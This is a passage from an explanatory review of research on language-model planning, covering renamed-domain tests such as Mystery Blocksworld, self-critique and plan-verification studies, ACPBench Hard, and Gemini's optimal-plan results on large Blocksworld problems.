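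Neither longer text nor misleading words can explain why GPT-4 failed on both renamed versions of Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld uses common English words, which take up few tokens, so length can't be the reason GPT-4 failed there. It also failed when the names were random strings, which carry no misleading meanings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success with ordinary names was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning, which should survive a change of names. This is the most plausible explanation for GPT-4's results.

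Coverage counts only correct plans, so it doesn't measure how close GPT-4's failed plans were to being correct. An experiment with LPG, a classical planner that can repair a flawed plan, suggests that they weren't close in Mystery Blocksworld. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans and 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plans and 15.8 from an empty one, so GPT-4's plans were no more useful than having no plan. With VAL's error reports, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 failed problems in ordinary Blocksworld but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld.

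When GPT-4 wrote out the state before and after each action, it solved 54 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, up from 26 but still only 9%. The same method had hardly helped it on ordinary problems. Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider the improvement significant, but it suggests that writing out the state mattered more once GPT-4 could no longer rely on the meaning of the names.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the mapping between the disguised names and the original ones. It solved 10% of the problems, compared with its usual 34% on ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so GPT-4 should have been able to come close to 34% by translating each problem, solving it and translating the plan back. It had both skills but mostly failed to combine them in a single answer.

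The newer models of 2024 did no better than GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld, although they did much better on ordinary Blocksworld. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 ordinary problems but only five Mystery Blocksworld problems. No model without a reasoning trace solved as many as 5% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

The first big change came with o1-preview, which solved 317 problems with misleading words. To check whether it had just learned the published vocabulary, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings. It solved 224 of those, so familiarity with the published words cannot fully explain its results. The drop from 317 to 224 is harder to interpret because the researchers also switched from English to a full PDDL description. On 200 Logistics problems, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% with random names.

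The renamed problems also took o1-preview longer, averaging 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings, compared with 40 seconds for ordinary Blocksworld problems. The suspected cap on its hidden reasoning may therefore have caused more failures on the renamed problems than on the ordinary ones.

Random names also made o1-preview worse at judging whether a plan existed. It recognised 16 of 100 unsolvable problems, compared with 27 under ordinary names, and wrote full plans for 79 of the 100. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

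Later models without long reasoning traces still depended heavily on names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but 18% of the Mystery versions. Renaming barely affects the best recent models on problems this small. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97% across four PlanBench sets, two of which had misleading names. Its scores on the four sets differed by only about one percentage point, so the misleading names must have made little difference. Telling the strongest models apart now requires larger problems than PlanBench's renamed ones.

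### Competition-size problems with random names

In the larger test, Corrêa and colleagues gave each model their 360 problems a second time with random names. Both versions were in PDDL with the same instructions, so only the names differed.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
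| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the classical planners LAMA (204) and DecStar (227), and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. A model that could only reproduce plans it associates with familiar words would solve far fewer problems.

Models that do better on problems with ordinary names do not always depend less on those names. GPT-5 solved 44 more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary names, but only ten more with random names. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose by 12 with ordinary names and by 28 with random names, so a test with only ordinary names would miss most of the improvement.

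In a few cases, models did better with random names. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of 45 Spanner problems with ordinary names and 41 with random ones, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per problem, so differences of a few problems in a single domain may be due to chance. For the same reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 problems is too small to show precisely how much ordinary names still helped it.

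Without meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its token limit. It might have solved some of the 14 lost problems with a higher limit.

### Did Gemini recognise the domains?

In the reasoning traces that Corrêa and colleagues read, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For instance, it could tell from the rules alone that a problem involved pushing boxes on a grid and was therefore Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

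The next table groups the domains this way. Each cell gives the number of problems solved, out of 45 per domain, first with ordinary names and then with random names.

| Domain | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19 → 3 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Floortile | 5 → 0 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Sokoban | 10 → 0 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Transport | 16 → 9 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
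| **Identified by Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 50 → 12 | 73 → 43 | 104 → 97 |
| Childsnack | 33 → 28 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Miconic | 27 → 14 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers | 9 → 5 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Spanner | 38 → 34 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| **Not identified** | 107 → 81 | 132 → 109 | 141 → 134 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently did not need to identify a domain to solve its renamed problems. It lost a net seven problems in the four domains it never identified, or 5% of its successes there, and a net seven in the domains it did identify, or 7%. If it had kept its score up mainly by identifying the domains, it should have lost far more problems in the four it never identified.

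Memory may still have helped, because a model can apply a method it has learned without mentioning where the method comes from. The totals are equal, but the results vary by domain. In the identified domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems in Floortile alone and gained four in Transport, and the losses might well be distributed differently in a second run.

In most of the unidentified domains, a model can do well without much search. Of the 134 renamed problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in these domains, 119 came from Childsnack, Miconic and Spanner, where a simple rule is enough to find a valid plan. To use such a rule, the model still had to work out from meaningless symbols that, for example, each spanner breaks after one use, and then apply this correctly over a long plan. This is good evidence that it can read unfamiliar rules and follow their consequences, but weaker evidence that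 it can compare many alternatives. In Rovers, where planning is harder, it solved 15 of 45 renamed problems, about the same as the 16 it solved with ordinary names.

The other two models lost more in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify. GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes there and 17% elsewhere, while DeepSeek R1 lost 76% there and 24% elsewhere. Perhaps the names matter most in these domains because they point to well-known methods, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regained that benefit by working out what the domains were. If so, recognizing the domains helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it lost no more problems in the domains it didn't recognize.

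Random names may also lower performance more in some domains than in others. In grid domains such as Floortile and Sokoban, the name of a square often contains its row and column. With random names, a model has to reconstruct the grid from separate facts about which squares are next to each other. Losing these coordinates cannot explain the drop in Blocksworld, where DeepSeek R1 solved 19 problems with the original names and three with random ones. The eight domains differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which of these explanations is correct.

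### Renaming a few names at a time

All these tests compare problems with and without their original names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names gradually. They used 40 small Blocksworld problems, each solvable in at most ten actions, and replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the nine action and predicate names with meaningless ones, so 25% is about two names. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that does not write a long reasoning trace before its answer.

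| Names replaced | Valid plans, of 40 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The sample is too small to show whether performance drops with each name removed or only once a few important ones are gone. The overall fall is more convincing because the same 40 problems appear in every row. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible, so it failed.

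It was important to use the same problems throughout the gradual test, because a model's score depends a lot on which problems it is given. In a separate test, Debnath and colleagues gave the same model 40 Blocksworld problems and 40 Mystery Blocksworld problems that were not renamed copies of each other. The model solved 30% of the first set and 35% of the second, which, taken at face value, would mean that renaming did no harm. In the gradual test, it had solved 67.5% of the ordinary problems.

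The two experiments gave the models very different room to reason, which may help explain why Qwen fell from 67.5% to 40.0% while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% on much larger problems. Qwen could write at most 2,048 tokens. The prompt told it to think step by step but to output only the plan, and the checker required every line of the answer to be an action, so a model could fail for writing out its working. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle, seven to ten times Qwen's limit.

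A model can often write a short plan straight away when the names are ordinary, but when they are meaningless it first has to work out what the actions do, which requires more text. The experiment by Debnath and colleagues therefore measures how much a model depends on names when it has to answer almost at once. It provides little evidence about models that can reason at length. They make no claim about the leading commercial models, which they did not have the resources to test.

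Even the figure for complete renaming may be too high. The published Mystery Blocksworld prompt still begins with the comment "Blocks planning domain", and the domain is named "mystery-blocks". If the fully renamed problems in the gradual test had the same header, Qwen's prompts still identified the domain as blocks.

### Writing a program instead of a plan

Meaningless names do not always lower a score. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 and two of Google's Gemini Flash models to write a Python program for each of ten domains, instead of a plan for each problem. Some programs were policies, which choose the next action in any state, and others were heuristics to guide a planner's search. The researchers then repeated the experiment with short labels in place of the names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)".

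Each domain had 90 test problems. Without meaningful names, the heuristics solved at least three more problems in three domains and at least three fewer in two. The policies solved at least three more in one domain and at least three fewer in two, Blocksworld and Satellite. The policies solved all 90 problems in each of Ferry, Miconic and Spanner without meaningful names.

Chen and colleagues think this challenges the idea that models only reason over the meanings of words or repeat memorised solutions, though they say that firm conclusions need more experiments. The procedure was also easier for the models than generating plans directly. Each model wrote ten programs of each kind for a domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training problems. The program then kept track of the state and never miscopied a name. Labels such as "o1" are also much shorter than random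 strings. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes derive a working method from rules without meaningful names. The losses in direct plan generation may come partly from having to keep track of those names over hundreds of steps.

Such labels are not harmless in every setting, as GPT-4o's failure on Blocksworld with numbered names showed.

### Is renaming a fair test?

People also find meaningless symbols harder to work with, so a lower score on renamed problems might not distinguish a model that reasons badly from a person who reasons well. This is plausible, but the best-known human comparison cannot test it, because Valmeekam and colleagues gave their 50 participants only problems about ordinary coloured blocks, and none in which objects "crave" each other.

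Even if many had failed, someone with a pencil and enough time could write down that "feast" means unstacking, translate the problem and solve it as usual. That person would probably be slower and make more mistakes, but would still be able to solve the problem. GPT-4 lost that ability, and recovered only a little of it when the prompt supplied the translation, so the objection is a poor defence of GPT-4. It fits the reasoning models much better. o1-preview took twice as long on Mystery Blocksworld as on the ordinary version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces but solved only slightly fewer problems. Such a small drop is not good evidence that a model cannot reason.

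Others doubt that renaming measures the right ability. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful action names, on the grounds that disguising them "would test symbol manipulation rather than the natural-language planning" that developers claim for their systems. Its benchmark replaces only the names of objects, and only in part. For example, "airplane_1" becomes "air_4f77ec", which still hints at an aeroplane. This makes it harder to recall an exact plan, but the model can still use what it knows about loading and flying. That knowledge is part of the ability under test if the question is whether a system can plan real deliveries, but a confounding factor if the question is whether the model can work from the stated rules alone.

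The same benchmark also includes two new domains, one about balancing computing loads and one about hospital beds. In the hospital domain, a plan has to allow for the dirty bed left behind when a patient is moved or discharged. A model is unlikely to have memorised solutions to such problems, but it can still use its general knowledge of hospitals. Renaming a well-known domain takes away the meaning of the words but leaves a structure that the model may recognise. A new domain with random names would remove both kinds of help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner come closest to such a test, although those domains were public long before Google trained the model.

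## Can a language model tell whether a plan is valid?

A model that writes an invalid plan might still be able to identify what is wrong with it. It could then check its own plans and try again until one passes, without a validator. In 2023, GPT-4 judged plans too inaccurately for this to work well, and self-criticism made its results worse on some tasks. Newer models are much more accurate. In a 2025 test based on PlanBench, GPT-5 misjudged fewer than one plan in 200.

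### One pass through the plan

For an ordinary program, checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the plan already settles what to do at each step. Suppose the plan for the four-block problem lacks "put-down b1". The program starts from the initial state and looks up the preconditions of each action in turn:

| Action | Precondition | True at this point? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. unstack b1 b4 | on b1 b4 | yes |
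| | clear b1 | yes |
| | handempty | yes |
| 2. unstack b4 b2 | on b4 b2 | yes |
| | clear b4 | yes, step 1 made it true |
| | handempty | no, step 1 made it false |

The program can stop here and report the impossible action and the missing fact. It does not need to check the last three actions or consider what the hand could have done instead. A person could easily miss the mistake, because b4 is clear and the rest of the plan stacks the right blocks in the right order.

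Checking the complete six-action plan takes 16 lookups, 14 for the preconditions and two for the goal facts. But finding one means searching a much larger space, because four blocks allow 32 different actions and so more than a billion possible sequences of six. A planner can use a heuristic to skip most of them, but planning is still PSPACE-complete in general, while the time needed to check a plan grows only in proportion to its length.

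Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that much of the early optimism about self-criticism rested on the idea that checking a plan is easier than generating one. They repeat the retrieval argument that this difference need not help a system that only matches familiar text, because a plan with one step missing closely resembles a valid one.

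The transformer architecture allows a model to learn this check, at least in domains like Blocksworld. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) proves this, under an idealised form of training, for "well-formed" domains, where an action never makes a fact true that is already true, or false that is already false. A checker can therefore find out whether a fact holds by keeping a count. The count starts at 1 if the fact was true initially and at 0 otherwise, goes up by 1 whenever an action makes the fact true, and goes down by 1 whenever an action makes it false. Before "unstack b4 b2", the count for "handempty" is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 in the full plan, but 1 − 1 = 0 without "put-down b1".

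Counting how often a fact is added and removed works in Blocksworld, which is well-formed, but fails in domains where an action may change nothing. For example, if a plan puts red balls in a bag twice and then removes them all with one action, the count is 1, though the bag contains no red balls. The checker has to find the last action that added or removed the fact. Sarrof and colleagues showed that in some such domains, transformers trained on short plans should not be expected to check longer ones reliably.

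Their experiments with small transformers agreed with the theory. After training on plans of up to 100 actions, the models remained accurate on plans of up to 200 in well-formed domains, but did worse in the version of the bag domain that allows redundant actions. They classified each plan without a reasoning trace. However, they were trained on many plans labelled correct or incorrect, which are rare in ordinary text, so a general language model may not have learned to check Blocksworld plans even though it could.

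### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 random Blocksworld problems and then judge them. GPT-4 wrote each plan from a prompt that included a solved example. It then received the domain description, the problem and the plan in a separate prompt, and had to judge whether the plan was valid and identify any errors. If it judged the plan invalid, it received its own criticism and wrote a new plan. This continued until GPT-4 approved a plan or reached 15 rounds, and the plan validator VAL checked the final plan.

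GPT-4 solved 40 of the problems in one attempt, 55 with self-criticism, and 88 with criticism from VAL instead. Part of the gain from 40 to 55 may be due to the extra attempts, regardless of the quality of the criticism.

Stechly and colleagues separated these effects by adding more comparisons, again with GPT-4 and 100 problems per domain.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
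| One attempt | 40 | 4 |
| Self-criticism, up to 15 rounds | 55 | 0 |
| VAL's verdict only, up to 15 rounds | 60 | 10 |
| VAL's verdict and the first error | 87 | 8 |
| VAL's verdict and all errors | 83 | 6 |
| Same prompt 15 times, any plan VAL accepts | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt 25 times, any plan VAL accepts | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 plans, no checker | 42 | 4 |

Asking GPT-4 the same question again, with no criticism, did better than self-criticism as long as VAL picked out the valid plans. Choosing the most common of 15 plans without a checker hardly helped. GPT-4 could therefore produce valid plans for many more problems than it solved at the first attempt, but it could not reliably identify the valid plans.

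Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of detail in the feedback makes little difference holds for Mystery Blocksworld but not for ordinary Blocksworld, where the score rose from 60 to 87 when the feedback named the first error. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each problem at each attempt, 15 independent attempts would solve almost all of them. It solved only 68, so it must have kept failing on the same problems. Naming the first error evidently helped it solve some problems that repeated attempts did not.

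### False approvals and false rejections

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an invalid plan (a false approval), the loop stops and the user receives a faulty plan with an assurance that it works. If it rejects a valid plan (a false rejection), the model tries to correct a mistake that does not exist, and its next plan may be worse. If the checker rejects every valid plan, the loop runs until it reaches its round limit and returns the last plan.

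The two studies emphasise different mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues warn about false approvals, since GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. But these figures cover only the final plan for each problem. The loop normally stops when GPT-4 approves a plan, so nearly all the final plans were bound to be approved ones. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, and the figures omit the approximately 248 plans it had already rejected.

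Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on 500 plans per planning domain:

| Domain | Invalid plans approved | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

The Blocksworld counts may not be exact, because they imply an overall accuracy of 82.4% but the paper reports 71.8%. Still, they suggest that GPT-4 catches most invalid plans when it judges each one once.

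A false-approval rate of 19% matters much more in a loop, because the checker can make a mistake on every failed attempt. If GPT-4 writes 15 invalid plans for a difficult problem and judges each independently, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.1855)¹⁵, or about 95%. So a checker that rejects about four out of five invalid plans can still approve one for almost every problem the model cannot solve. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which 38 of 45 invalid final plans were approved.

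False rejections were the main problem in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected almost every plan. Its accuracy was 79.6%, but a checker that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%, because most of the plans were invalid. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, the number of problems it solved fell from four to none. It also rejected 113 of 118 correct answers in graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, and its score fell from 16 to 2. Stechly and colleagues stress false rejections because they tested these tasks as well, while the 2023 study covered only ordinary Blocksworld.

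GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. In the planning domains, GPT-4 often misstated whether a precondition was met. In a number puzzle whose answers must equal 24, it sometimes calculated 24 correctly but still marked the answer wrong.

### How self-criticism began to work

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a similar loop with models from October 2024 and obtained much larger gains. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the problems in PDDL with 16 solved examples, wrote a plan, and then criticised and revised it up to ten times. VAL scored the final plans but gave the model feedback only in a separate run, which showed how well the loop would work with a perfect checker.

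| Problem set | One attempt | Self-criticism | VAL's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3%* | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8%* | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder Logistics, up to 8 packages | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

\* With five votes on each plan.

With three to five blocks, self-criticism helped almost as much as a perfect checker would have. In Mystery Blocksworld and the harder Logistics set, even perfect feedback left more than 60% of the problems unsolved (last column). The main obstacle there was writing a valid plan, so a better critic could not have helped much.

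The prompt for criticism differed from the one GPT-4 received in 2023. It included the PDDL domain, with the rules for every action, and a procedure for checking each action in the plan: find its preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. A validator follows the same steps in its single pass through a plan. In some runs, the model also judged each plan five times, and the majority judgment was taken as the verdict.

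Bohnet and colleagues tested which of these changes mattered by removing them one after another on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini solved between 55% and 57% of these problems on the first attempt.

| Prompt for criticism | Solved after up to ten revisions |
|---|---|
| Complete, with five votes | 84.6% |
| Without voting | 79.7% |
| Also without examples of checked plans | 79.5% |
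| Also without the PDDL domain | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to check each action | 57.5% |

Removing the three-step procedure, including its instruction to write out each state, caused the largest single loss, about ten percentage points. The shortest prompt still included an instruction to reason step by step, but it produced almost no gain over the first attempt. It also led to the fewest model calls, because Gemini approved plans sooner. The individual effects might have differed in size if the researchers had removed the elements in another order.

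These results partly support the argument about retrieval. Without detailed instructions, Gemini judged plans poorly, as one would expect if it relied on their general appearance. But a model that could only retrieve similar text should not improve so much when told to track the state. Gemini could evidently check plans, at least short ones, but not reliably unless the prompt explained how.

Self-criticism also improved other capable models. On the problems with three to five blocks, it raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld and gained only modestly on Logistics. A checking procedure helps little if the model cannot follow it accurately. Gemini's remaining mistakes were mostly false approvals, and false rejections were very rare.

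### Newer models as judges

In these loops, the final score depends on both writing and judging plans. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) measured judging alone on a simplified version of PlanBench's verification test. The models only had to say whether a plan was valid, without identifying the fault. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, 99.6%.

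The published figures imply that GPT-4o approved about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones, so in a loop it would have discarded many good plans. GPT-5 approved about 0.5% of the invalid plans and rejected about 0.4% of the valid ones. It was more accurate when it judged plans directly than when it translated them for an outside checker, which gave the right verdict in 95.9% of cases where the translation was usable.

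With a false-approval rate of 0.5%, the chance of approving at least one of 15 invalid plans falls from about 95% to about 7%. This estimate assumes that GPT-5 judges its own failed plans as well as it judges PlanBench's ready-made ones. Its own mistakes may be harder to spot, because whatever led it to write an impossible step may also lead it to overlook that step. PlanBench's problems are also small, so the result does not show how well GPT-5 would check a plan of several hundred actions.

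Self-criticism has not helped in every recent test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* compared six prompting methods on 50 tasks, using four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In one method, the model criticised and revised its own plan. Some methods raised some models' scores by up to 20 percentage points, but no gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks for each combination of model and method, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

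In a second part of the study, the models acted as agents, taking one action at a time in a simulator. A single impossible action ended the attempt. Neither a critic nor a memory of earlier failures improved on ReAct, a basic method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, while the best model that wrote complete plans solved 78%. The agents could look up the current state at any time but mostly acted without doing so, and most of their failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold.

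The models also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. This is much harder than checking a plan, because it means ruling out every possible plan.

### ACPBench and ACPBench Hard

Checking a plan involves several smaller skills, such as knowing which actions are possible and what each one changes. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests such skills separately in 13 domains, with yes-or-no and four-option questions. Its follow-up, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), has 1,040 open questions, so a model has to produce the answer itself.

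The next table shows six of the eight kinds of question in ACPBench Hard, with answers for the four-block problem. The first column of scores gives the best result among 11 large models in the original study. The second gives the results of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model tested in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as part of a statistical study of planning skills.

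| Question | Example answer | Best of 11 models | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability: which actions are possible at the start? | unstack b1 b4, pick-up b3 | 44% | 39% |
| Next state: what does "unstack b1 b4" change? | True: holding b1, clear b4. False: on b1 b4, clear b1, handempty | 89% | 76% |
| Validation: which action in the faulty plan is the first impossible one? | the second, unstack b4 b2 | 78% | 93% |
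| Reachability: which fact can never become true? | on b1 b1 | 68% | 57% |
| Action reachability: which action can never become possible? | stack b1 b1 | 13% | 7% |
| Landmarks: which fact must become true in every plan? | holding b4 | 56% | 54% |

The remaining questions ask either for an action that brings the goal closer or for unnecessary steps in a plan. The best scores in the original study were 80% on the first kind and 65% on the second.

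The two columns of scores are not a fair comparison of the models. Kokel and colleagues limited most models, including DeepSeek R1, to 1,000 tokens per answer, whereas Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 32,768. R1 normally writes a reasoning trace much longer than 1,000 tokens, so the limit may be why it answered only 5% of the applicability questions correctly.

Validation has improved the most. It was among the hardest tasks in the original ACPBench, where GPT-4o answered 62% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and guessing would have given 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 90% on those questions, but only 26% on the open-ended validation questions in ACPBench Hard. Most of its wrong answers there gave a step number that was off by one, so about 90% of its answers were within one step of the fault.

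Qwen's score of 93% on the validation questions does not show that it can reliably tell valid plans from invalid ones, because every plan in the test is invalid. Kokel and colleagues made each question by replacing one action in a valid plan with an impossible one, and the model only has to locate that action. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would wrongly reject a valid plan.

The low scores on applicability are more surprising, because a program can answer these questions by going through the list of actions once. Deciding whether a fact is reachable is PSPACE-hard in general, yet the models did better on reachability. Computational difficulty therefore seems to matter little to a language model, although the questions also demand different amounts of work. An applicability answer is correct only if it lists every possible action and no others, whereas a reachability answer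 needs just one suitable fact, which may be obvious. If incomplete lists with no made-up actions received partial credit, o1-preview's applicability score would rise from 44% to 57%.

Huang and colleagues compared the open questions with the versions that supply possible answers. The table gives the accuracy across the models they tested, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Skill | Open question | Four options | Yes or no |
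|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 46% | 49% | 71% |
| Next state | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| Applicability | 16% | 79% | 82% |
| Reachability | 29% | 72% | 75% |
| Landmarks | 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Action reachability | 3% | 66% | 63% |

Guessing explains part of the difference, since random guesses are right 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions. But the gap in applicability is far too large for guessing alone to explain. The models could usually tell whether a given action was possible but rarely listed all the possible actions. So for language models too, checking a proposed answer to these questions is easier than finding one. The gap between the open and four-option versions is smallest for validation, probably because the open question already includes the plan to be checked.

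## What does a model do while it works out a plan?

A validator checks only the finished plan, so a high score does not show whether a model searched among alternatives or followed a fixed procedure. Researchers have therefore studied the length of the plans, the text that models write before they answer, and the numbers inside the models. Most of these studies use Blocksworld, and the work suggests that models follow a procedure step by step more often than they search.

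### Shortest plans for tall towers

In their 2026 study of optimality, Bohnet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of a shortest plan. Each problem starts with several towers, and the task is to build one new tower from a few goal blocks. The other blocks may end up anywhere.

In three of the four problem families, no original tower contains more than one goal block. Every block above a goal block is then simply in the way and has to move once, which takes two actions. The lowest block of the new tower can stay where it is, and each of the other goal blocks moves once. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks above *b*, a shortest plan has this many actions:

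*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1), summed over all *b* in *T*

In one problem, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks lie above b3 and three above b16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Putting every block on the table first would take 90, because 44 blocks start on top of another block. A plan of 22 actions therefore shows that the model left most blocks alone. To find it, the model had to work out which blocks stand above b3 from facts that the PDDL file lists in scrambled order.

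Each prompt contained the PDDL domain, the problem and one solved example, the familiar four-block problem with its six-action plan. The table shows how many problems Gemini and the planner LAMA solved.

| Family | What grows | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, to about 1,000 blocks; one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
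| Harvest | Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | Towers, heights and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

The shortest plans listed for High Towers have odd lengths, but the formula gives only even ones. Those problems apparently need one more action than the formula includes, probably to lift the goal block.

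All the valid plans in High Towers and the Grand Challenge were as short as possible, which fits the claim in the paper's abstract that language models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". But in Harvest, Gemini solved only 21% of the problems optimally. Five of its 14 valid plans there were too long, including one with 456 actions where 268 would have been enough. The paper also gives a success rate of about 58% for both kinds of Harvest, but its detailed results come to 33% and 36%. Over all four families, Gemini found a valid plan for 61 of 174 problems, and 43 of those plans were as short as possible.

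Some of the failures were probably small slips. In the Grand Challenge, five of Gemini's 17 failed plans had the optimal number of actions, so Gemini may have chosen the right blocks but confused a name or the order of two steps. Other failed plans were nowhere near a solution, such as a 16-action plan for a Harvest problem that needs 1,614 actions.

The comparison with planners is less impressive than it looks, partly because LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, a thirtieth of the time Corrêa and colleagues allowed it. A planner that can handle any domain also has to consider 2*n*² actions for *n* blocks, which is 720,000 for 12 towers of 50 blocks. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved at most one problem in the whole study.

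In High Towers, Harvest and the Grand Challenge, no goal block lies above another, so the deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find cannot occur. A short program could solve all of these problems optimally by putting the blocks above each goal block on the table and then building the new tower from the bottom up. Gemini's shortest plans are evidence that it can follow this procedure over hundreds of actions, but they are not evidence that it succeeded at a search that LAMA couldn't do.

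Interleaved Harvest gives a better idea of how Gemini worked. When a tower contains two goal blocks, a shortest plan moves the upper one straight onto the new tower, whereas the simple procedure puts it on the table and moves it again later. Gemini found a shortest plan for only five of the 50 problems, and most of its other valid plans were 25 to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing towers. They also write that LAMA's plans were consistently longer than Gemini's, but LAMA found the shorter plan for the problems with eight and ten towers.

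### Blocksworld as a graph

To test whether Gemini depended on its knowledge of blocks, the researchers rewrote the problems as puzzles about a graph. The table becomes a root node, the hand becomes a transfer node that can hold one other node, and an arrow from n4 to n1 means that b1 is on b4. A node without outgoing arrows is a leaf, which corresponds to a clear block. The four-block problem then looks like this:

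```
Initial graph:  R -> n2,  R -> n3,  n2 -> n4,  n4 -> n1
Goal pattern:   n1 -> n2,  n3 -> n4
```

The plan has the same structure as before.

| PDDL action | Graph operation |
|---|---|
| unstack b1 b4 | DETACH_NODE(n1, n4) |
| put-down b1 | ATTACH_TO_ROOT(n1) |
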